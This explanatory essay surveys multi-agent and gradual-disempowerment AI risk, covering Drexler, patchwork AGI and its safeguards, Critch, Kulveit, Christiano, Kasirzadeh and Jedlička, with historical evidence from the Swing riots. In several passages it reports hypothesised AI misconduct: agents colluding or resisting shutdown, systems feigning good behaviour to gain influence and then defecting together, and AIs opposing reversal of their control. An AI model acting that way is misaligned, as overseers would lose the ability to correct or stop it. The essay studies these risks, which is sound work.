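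Kelly thinks superhuman AI is a myth because of what intelligence is, whereas Drexler accepts that services could become superhuman at every task, perhaps quickly. Drexler's claim is about how people build and organise these services. In workshop slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he calls the model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. Developers could build a single agent that constantly transforms itself, but he sees little reason to if services can deliver the same value with more control.

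Unlike Kelly, Drexler offers a way for systems to restrain one another. He argues that separate services can compete and check each other's work, that collusion between them is fragile, and that AI security services could contain a dangerous agent built later. He also admits that the model brings "ample risks". Services could empower bad actors, make products more addictive or help someone develop a dangerous agent. In his view, the hard questions concern what people will choose to do with such abilities. A government with superb services for surveillance, propaganda and policing could dominate its citizens even if every service worked as intended.

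The model also understates the demand for agents with loose instructions. Somebody who wants money may prefer an agent that earns it by whatever means it finds to a set of services that each wait for a task. By 2026 the boundaries between services had also become weaker than in Drexler's example. The same language model may translate a letter, write software and book a flight, so the boundary between services is often the set of permissions a company gives each copy, which the company can quickly expand.

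### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, treat Drexler's model as a forerunner of their own and focus on how it could go wrong. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of AI agents that can do all these tasks together, although no single agent can.

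Their example is a group of four AI agents that together write a financial report on a company, which none of them could do alone. Agent A, which can plan and write, asks Agent B, which can search, to find market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the key figures from the filings. Suppose it finds that revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million in a year, while net income fell from $20 million to $16 million. Agent D, which can run code, calculates that revenue grew by 15 per cent but that the profit margin shrank from 10 per cent to about 7. Agent A then writes that the company is growing but becoming less profitable, and uses B's news to suggest why.

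Cost is the main reason to expect many AI systems to share the work. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Common standards for how agents exchange messages and use tools make agents easier to combine. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. A better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make a group of existing agents more capable. People might not even notice that the group had become generally capable, because there would be no single system to test. Some people might do narrow jobs within the group, working towards goals that the agents set.

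*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how agents might come to divide up roles. Two agents meet and each decides whether to go ahead or defer. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Self-interested agents that randomise independently average 2.5 points, while agents that reliably take opposite roles average 4. Each agent carries a record of its past behaviour, which others can partly see. When the feedback between records and behaviour passes a threshold, small random differences grow into lasting roles. With many kinds of encounter, these roles may appear one by one or suddenly, many at once. Puelma Touzel calculates that a platform's operator could predict which will happen by monitoring how agents' records vary together.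 The results come from theory and simulation, so they show that sudden coordination is possible, but not that commercial agents would behave this way.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards:

- **Market design.** Agents trade inside a controlled environment with limited access to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and it may have to deposit a bond that it forfeits if it acts maliciously. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity surges.
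- **Safety of each agent.** Before it enters the market, an agent has to meet standards for resisting manipulation, and authorised people must be able to shut it down.
- **Monitoring.** Independent overseers watch for jumps in collective ability and for tight clusters of agents that might be turning into a core of general intelligence.
- **Regulation.** Law assigns liability for what groups of agents do, insurers charge more for risky ones, and taxes or other limits stop anyone from gathering too much computing power.

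Proponents of this view argue that a market of many AI agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's internal reasoning. But many of the measures for governing such a market are only proposals, and some would conflict with each other. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Enforcement needs some central authority, and powerful people or the agents collectively might capture that authority and use it against everyone else.

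Tomašev and colleagues also see that domination could return if a group of agents gained enough power to outcompete the rest of the market and resist attempts to stop it. Even agents that are not copies of one model may compete less than they appear to, because pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

### Systems in balance, people pushed out

Even if none of this happens and AI systems do keep one another in check, people could still lose their place. Rivals can preserve the balance among themselves at a third party's expense, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did in 1772 when each took a piece of Poland.

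Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how this could happen with AI. A "multipolar" world is one with several powers. In Critch's multipolar failures, AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues regardless of which participants carry out its steps. Critch compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where the group still gets there if somebody wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

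Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run a company. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, because they can make deals faster. Most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages. The companies sell people many cheap goods, so a court that judges competition by the prices consumers pay finds no harm. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. When people realise that the companies' aims have drifted away from human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

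Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow them or lose influence. The ending is the same each time because competition to produce more continues. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down a particular system may not be enough. He wants every AI system to have strong preferences against marginalising people, and societies to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways of doing business.

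Critics replied in the online discussion of the post that the story assumes ordinary misalignment without saying so. They argued that if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it could automate, trade and grow as fast as its rivals and still hand over the proceeds. It would also try to secure air and water, because shareholders need them. An honest AI chief executive would warn its board about where things were heading and seek an agreement with other companies, since a ruined planet would be bad for all of them. One critic added that looking after people would take very little of an advanced economy's resources, so companies that did it should not fall far behind.

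Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might begin by meeting its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course, then cut back the meetings because they slow the company down, even though the AI warns that it will make more decisions the board dislikes. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none dares to go first, and competition law may stop them from agreeing to do so. Critch accepted that looking after people might take few resources in the long run, but thought that companies which ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation describes a company only if small errors build on each other and nobody corrects them.

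The critics are right that competition alone does not explain why well-aligned companies would let their owners suffocate. Critch's story is a thought experiment, and the route to extinction is its weakest part. A milder version, in which boards gradually give up decisions they would rather keep, needs much less to go wrong, and it is enough to show that a balance among AI systems need not keep a society stable. It would lead to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment. Drexler disagrees even with the milder version, because he thinks competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The strength of that incentive will depend on how much an organisation loses by pausing for human judgement. A drug company may lose nothing by waiting a week for its directors to approve a new research programme, while a trading firm may miss a trade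 by waiting a minute.

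## The view that people lose influence step by step, without a crisis

In Critch's story, company boards hand decisions to AI one at a time because slower companies lose business. Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and its conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (July 2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and governments even if no AI system ever sought power and each one did the job it was given.

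### Six claims about institutions

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has six parts:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
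4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when a rich industry buys political influence.
6. If several systems drift together, people may end up disempowered, and in the worst case unable to stay alive.

The second claim makes the central distinction, between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is deliberate action to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit control is the influence people have merely because an institution needs them. If a president orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, voters can exercise explicit control by removing him at the next election. The soldiers have implicit control because they may refuse, perhaps because they have relatives in the crowd, and a president who expects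 this may never give the order. If autonomous weapons replaced the soldiers, the election would still take place, but the president would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike only works if the employer needs the strikers, and an election result only takes effect if officials and soldiers act on it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suspect that implicit control gives people more influence than explicit control does.

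The first claim is open to doubt. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Employers and the state needed those citizens throughout. Being needed evidently gives ordinary people little say over particular policies, though it may still protect them from far worse treatment. The argument requires only this weaker protection, since Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

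### The economy

People are now both the workers and the consumers in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American output, and that pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she has wages to spend and because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages too, and none of them has to care about her. Markets are not inherently ethical, as human trafficking shows, but while most money goes to workers, companies have good reason to make what workers want.

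Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both, which would leave displaced workers with no harder task to move on to. It could also make spending decisions, such as which supplier a company uses or which products a household buys. People would then have less influence over demand even while they still had money.

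Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that would push companies to replace people with AI, and an accountancy firm could face all of them. Competitive pressure comes from a rival that lets AI approve routine accounts without a partner's review, and so works faster and charges less. Scalability matters because an accountant takes years to train, while anyone with enough computers can copy a working AI system. Gaps in governance also matter, because the firm pays social security contributions and obeys employment law for each person it hires, but software carries few such costs. Finally, anticipatory disinvestment can begin before the AI is any good, and a mistaken forecast could start it as easily as a correct one. If students in 2028 expect machines to do accounts by 2035, fewer of them train, and firms close their trainee schemes. By 2035 accountants are scarce, and firms turn to AI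 partly for that reason.

In the relative version of economic disempowerment, people stay prosperous, but nearly all economic activity might eventually go into running AI, including calculations that serve no human purpose. The early years might look like a success, because wages in the paper's simplified model rise for a while before they collapse.

In the absolute version, automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a state allowance rises by 3 per cent a year while the price of electricity rises by 8 per cent, after ten years the allowance is about a third larger but buys 38 per cent less electricity. Entertainment might be almost free by then, but a household could still be unable to afford enough heating. This would happen only if a very rich society refused its members a small part of its output, so it depends on what happens to the state.

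### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs, values, art and media, and they base their account of it on theories of cultural evolution. Useful practices, such as a recipe or a way of settling quarrels, tend to spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. People also guide culture deliberately through schools, criticism and content moderation.

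AI could take over the writing, recommending and discussing through which ideas spread. A destructive ideology might then last even if it ruined everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text. But people mostly spread it themselves, because they found Sydney entertaining, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

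The incentives to adopt AI are partly emotional. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people can get from friends, and someone who refuses to use AI may lose touch with those who do. People needed years to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people develop defences against them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence within the states where they live. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but people would find it harder to correct harmful trends. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer follow the culture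 around them, or networks of AI systems use them in ideological battles that they barely understand.

One reply is that people with money would pay for culture that does them good. If AI makes engaging films and articles very cheap to produce, a group with 1 per cent of the budget might compete with one that has the other 99 per cent. However, this reply takes people's tastes as given. Culture also shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence which films and articles people pay for.

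### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and even a dictator needs secret police who obey him. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence on people helped to make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that in South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments' investment in education and the rule of law helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

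AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes on automated companies could replace taxes on wages, giving governments less reason to care whether their citizens are healthy and educated. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. AI could also draft and interpret laws that officials now apply with some discretion.

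Governments would have their own reasons to adopt AI. A country that kept people in charge of its defences might fear a faster rival. AI administrators would be cheap and consistent, and they wouldn't take bribes, build a personal following or resign on principle. Citizens would welcome the end of bribery, but replacing human officials would also remove people who might expose or obstruct an abuse.

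Relative disempowerment could look like good government, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law was. A committee that wanted to check an AI decision would need more AI to understand it. Under absolute disempowerment, nobody could follow the law without AI help, the authorities would stop protests before they began, and the state would treat human involvement as a source of error to remove.

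### How one loss leads to the next

Suppose a country gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 10 per cent from taxes on highly automated companies. Freight companies then replace most of their drivers and dispatchers with AI. The workers lose income, and their union loses its main source of leverage because a strike no longer stops deliveries. Other industries follow, and ten years later taxes on wages provide 30 per cent of revenue and taxes on highly automated companies provide 40 per cent.

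Parliament now debates a law that would require a person to make the final decision on loans, dismissals and welfare benefits. The companies threaten to move abroad, and the finance minister takes the threat seriously because their taxes pay for former drivers' allowances. The companies also have money for lobbying and own some of the social networks on which people discuss the bill. Parliament passes a weak version full of exemptions. Banks and welfare offices then replace their own staff, and when the next such bill comes up, even fewer of its supporters can put pressure on parliament by withholding work or taxes.

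Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can be harmful as easily as protective, so the state and the economy may not keep each other in check. Regulators stop companies from cheating customers, but the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. The paper adds that attempts to protect people in one area can weaken their position in another. State allowances would make up for lost wages, but they would also give the state economic power over people who used to have economic power over the state. If people then asked the state to protect them from manipulative media, they would also give it power over what they read.

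Critics have asked why institutions that now serve people fairly well wouldn't help one another keep doing so. The paper's answer is that every institution faces its own incentives to replace people, so none can be relied on to protect the others. That is plausible for the later rounds. In the first round, though, most voters still earn wages and pay most of the taxes, and they could insist on a strong law. The process starts only if they see no reason to do so or can't agree on what the law should say.

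### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked.

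Machine learning improves the pursuit of measurable goals more than the pursuit of goals that are hard to measure, so Christiano expects measurable substitutes to displace real aims, a process he calls "going out with a whimper". A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors might own ever more valuable shares while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they were affecting the world. At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complex for anyone to correct without AI, which would itself be pursuing something measurable.

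The second half of his essay describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as this helps them gain it. Many of these systems might stop cooperating at the same time during a war or a serious cyberattack, by which time people could no longer manage without them.

In Christiano's account, both halves happen if people fail at "intent alignment", which means making AI systems try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues think that succeeding at this would not be enough. Much of the later debate is about that difference.

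### Accumulated damage that ends in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that a catastrophe need not come from one sudden act by a superintelligent machine. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, lesser harms build up and weaken a society's resilience until it cannot recover from a further shock. Her claim differs from the one about disempowerment because she describes institutions visibly breaking down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep working very well for somebody or something else.

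She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. America and China lead separate economic blocs with incompatible technology. Fabricated videos and documents are so common that people can no longer agree on basic facts, and household devices are easy to hack.

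Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI trading, crash, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people have stopped trusting official information. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. Governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have survived the same cyberattack.

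Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread round the world, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of monitoring bodies for different sectors that would share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so regulators can't yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to collapse.

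The same precaution can sometimes guard against the risks in both accounts. A hospital that trains its staff to work without AI can keep going in a blackout, and it also remains dependent on people. But a precaution against one risk can make the other worse. If an AI system repels attacks better than any engineer, handing it the power grid could make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely while leaving people with even less control.

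### Warnings from people's own AI systems

A common objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that well-aligned AI would prevent it. A capable and loyal assistant could tell its user how a new law would affect her influence in twenty years. It could also negotiate for her, and millions of assistants could arrange agreements too complicated for their users to reach alone. On this view, people could lose their influence without noticing only if their AI systems were hiding something or were incompetent.

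Supporters of the argument reply that a ministry's AI would be loyal to the ministry. If it served the institution's interests, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the result could be a dictatorship. An individual's AI assistant would have a different problem, because people want incompatible things. Someone may want a say in the future but also cheap services, no arguments with her neighbours and no bad news. An assistant could satisfy most of these wishes for decades while her influence shrank.

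In the online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant called current technical plans for alignment "necessary but not sufficient". Another disagreed, arguing that "corrigibility" would solve this problem. He used the term to mean, roughly, that an AI system would work as an extension of its user and remain open to correction.

The objection is strong against any story in which people lose power because they don't understand what is happening. It is weaker where they understand but can't agree, like the boards in Critch's story, because even when everyone would gain from an agreement, they still have to settle who gets how much. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people, so the disagreement is mainly about whether ordinary people would get delegates as capable as those of large companies, and whether institutions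 would have to listen to them.

### Shareholders without jobs

Another reply is that people could lose their jobs but keep control as owners. A company's managers already understand its business better than its shareholders do, yet the shareholders usually get the profits. If AI managers were at least as loyal as human ones, people could live on investments chosen by AI advisers.

Ownership would be less secure if owners' work were no longer needed. Somebody who loses her savings today can still earn wages, but an owner whose work nobody wants would depend entirely on the state to enforce her property rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats, for example, owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

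Legal title can also outlast real control, sometimes for centuries. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. Critics point out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after he defied Parliament. This history is therefore a poor model for a loss of power that nobody notices, even though the royal title survived.

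The reply about ownership is stronger evidence that some people would keep control than that most would. Many households own little or no capital, and the law often keeps small investors out of private companies during their fastest growth. AI systems have no better access to those investments, so the likely beneficiaries are rich people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore treats extreme concentration of power among people as a greater danger, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch, by contrast, gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements. A family without shares might see little difference between losing its influence to AI systems and losing it to a few hundred billionaires.

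### How long voters would have

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. A slow process gives them many chances to act, and at first they still have votes, money and the ability to strike. Jedlička's complaint that the scenario leaves out organised opposition supports this objection.

Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Incomes would be rising, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether AI-run companies were any worse than the old kind. He expects populist reform movements but thinks most would aim at the wrong targets. A country that did slow down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

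Christiano said on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that people will eventually be unable to reverse such changes. They would have no alternative to the automated system, and it would be powerful enough to stop them. By then AIs would be doing nearly everything important, and they would not want the changes reversed.

So voters would have to act on early signs, while life was still good. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become, among other things. Governments could then require human oversight or tax AI revenue to support human work. The researchers expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and because countries that adopt it alone may lose ground to others. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment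 from AI*, which raises the same fears, calls all the known options horrible. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

### Less influence but better lives

Some critics accept that people may lose influence but deny that this has to be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Most people would rather have a safe autopilot than a vote on how to land the plane. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions of disempowerment could resemble a utopia, in which benevolent machines run society well and people are happy.

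Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence enormous even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct society's resources to ends they choose. Readers who care only about welfare may not be persuaded, but they still have a practical reason to care about influence, because it lets people correct mistakes. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control for a few hours, but can complain, sue or find another surgeon if it goes badly. If a society handed its courts, food supply and police to AI and kept no means of taking them back, it would be relying on those systems to stay benevolent through every later change in their design. Whether that is reasonable depends on how sure people can be about the systems before they give up the power to replace them.

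## The view that integration provokes organised conflict

A slow loss of influence can go on for decades only if people put up with it. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that they would. In August 2026 he published a critique of the scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. He expects organised conflict over AI, which could change its course or stop it.

### People as onlookers

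An AI company might lay off staff, spend part of the savings on lobbying and win looser rules that allow more lay-offs. But the lay-offs might also anger voters, who could elect a government that taxes the company and tightens the rules again. Jedlička objects that neither scenario allows for such a reaction.

He blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He cites the historian Alex Roland against this view. Roland compares an invention to an open door. People decide to open the door and then decide whether to walk through it.

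The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to contain it. Their argument also allows for a great deal of resistance in the early years, but they don't address how a fight in those years might change everything that follows.

### How a gradual course could bend

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms through which integration could provoke organised conflict, starting with how people interpret AI. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. If a company blames AI for job cuts that bad management caused, the public may still turn against AI. He expects disagreement about AI to last because so much money depends on the debate and because many people credit AI with empathy or even sentience,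 so it seems to intrude on what makes people human in a way the power loom did not.

Beliefs have political effects once people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and movements that adopted his prediction then helped cause such conflicts. Jedlička imagines a similar split over AI. "AI-loyalists", including employees of AI companies and everyone else whose income depends on the industry's growth, would be on one side, and people who know AI mainly through lost work or autonomy would be on the other. If either side mobilised, it would provoke the other. He adds that the workers under threat today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier victims of automation did.

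Another mechanism is lock-in, which makes early choices hard to reverse. His example is railways. British companies fought over gauge, the distance between the rails, until Parliament settled the matter in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge displace more than twenty others. AI involves comparable choices, such as whether developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. A small protest at the right moment could therefore matter more than a huge one ten years later.

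Conflict will also vary between countries, and one might have riots over AI while its neighbour stays calm. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may soften job losses, while China's government can control both the use of AI and what people say about it. The United States leaves more to companies. These differences are a good objection to any scenario in which the whole world declines at the same speed, but they don't address Christiano's worry that a country that slows down will fall behind the others.

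The last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, are psychological. People become attached to whatever comforts them. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security while separated from their mothers. Reactance is the urge to win back a threatened freedom. A man whose AI system reminds him to take his pills may come to see it as a companion, or may resent it as controlling. On a large scale, such reactions could lead some people to defend AI and others to oppose it. However, a child's need for comfort is very different from an adult's politics, and the robot study provides no evidence that one affects the other.

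All this makes a smooth decline look less inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely any other course is. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong each mechanism is, and he admits that he hasn't turned the mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

### A break caused by expectation

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" to mean a threshold beyond which AI improves so fast that life changes completely. Jedlička distinguishes this from what he calls a "social singularity", a break in the development of society that people cause because they expect the technological one. The social break can happen years before the technological singularity, or even if the technological singularity never happens.

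In one hypothetical case, most people in a country become convinced in 2029 that AI will do nearly all office work by 2032. Banks stop lending to young lawyers, unions call a general strike, and a new government closes the largest data centres. No AI system can do all that work yet, and after the closures perhaps none ever will, in which case people's belief in the prediction has kept it from coming true. In another version, the government crushes the strike, the data centres stay open and the prediction comes true.

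Jedlička counts a response only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so a protest or a delayed permit does not qualify on its own. But his definition does not specify the direction of the change. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may spend heavily to build it sooner, and this too would be society reorganising itself around an expectation. American limits on chip exports to China already rest partly on expectations about advanced AI, and it is hard to tell from the definition whether they qualify. The concept is a useful reminder that forecasts can change what they forecast, but it is much less useful for prediction. Jedlička accepts that a society might follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt interrupts it without warning.

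### Luddites and threshing machines

Jedlička's historical case begins with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He describes them as opponents of the power loom, which was true mainly in Lancashire. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, knitters smashed stocking frames of a kind their families had used for generations, because employers were using the frames to make shoddy goods at low wages. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use.

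The riots of 1830 to 1832, named after their mythical leader Captain Swing, are better evidence because economists have studied them parish by parish. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which meant beating the crop with a flail to separate the grain from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

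Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified machines from farm sales and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

That comparison isn't conclusive, since farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, and places with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers mostly avoided growing wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work. Because the clay long predated threshing machines, it can serve as a roughly random assignment of more machines to some parishes than others.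 Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and less than half as many riots. Before 1830, heavy soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

By this method, each extra recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That looks far too high, since the average parish had 0.3 riots, and part of the reason is that newspapers missed most machines. Caprettini and Voth found advertisements mentioning a threshing machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked them. If newspapers missed the same share elsewhere, each machine, recorded or not, would have caused about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

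The method works only if soil affected the riots through the machines alone. The lack of earlier unrest makes a long-standing difference between wheat parishes and others unlikely, but it cannot rule out something specific to 1830, such as a worse harvest in wheat country. The study also does not claim that machines were the only cause. Landowners had enclosed common land where labourers used to keep animals, the harvest was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium.

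The link between machines and riots seems to have depended heavily on whether workers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing centre, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample. If they hold, unrest depends on more than the speed of job losses, and a region with no other work could revolt at a pace of change that a city with plenty of jobs would absorb.

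### Repression first, then reform for other people

The British state did not break down. Soldiers ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. Two years later Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which redistributed seats and gave more men the vote.

In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) compared the number of riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the share of seats that supporters of reform won there in the 1831 election. They concluded that voters who had seen the violence at first hand became more likely to elect reformers. Only 344,000 people could vote in these constituencies, so a fairly privileged minority made this choice, out of fear of something worse.

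*What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examined the Commons vote on the reform bill in March 1831, before that election. It found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part, violence in towns had some influence, and violence in the countryside had no detectable influence. The rural riots may therefore have changed who was elected to Parliament without changing how sitting members voted.

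Farm labourers gained little from this. The Act left them without the vote, and in 1834 a new law made poor relief harsher. The case supports Jedlička's claim that labour-saving technology can provoke organised violence and that such violence can change a country's politics. It gives much less support to the hope that workers who lose their jobs will benefit.

### Decades in which output outgrew wages

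These riots took place during a longer period that some economists treat as a warning about AI. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on their workers' misery. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two fifths by the middle of the nineteenth century. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

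Allen explains both phases with a model of the whole economy. New machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose, and owners invested part of them. Once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages could rise along with productivity. In this account, the recovery came from investment and did not require protest.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the figures with newer data and found a much smaller gap. By 1840 output per worker was 44 per cent above its 1770 level and workers' real earnings were 27 per cent above theirs. He also pointed out that workers' share of income depends on their wages relative to the price of the goods they make, which determines their real cost to employers, rather than the price of what they buy, such as bread and rent. British exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, so wages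 measured against the price of British output had risen by more, 40 per cent, which was nearly as much as productivity.

Crafts therefore estimated labour's share of national income at 61 per cent in 1770 and 60 per cent in 1860, with a dip in between. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income, but the gain came from landowners, whose rents fell from 22 per cent to under 9. He concluded that this period is not a precedent for technology taking income from workers as a class.

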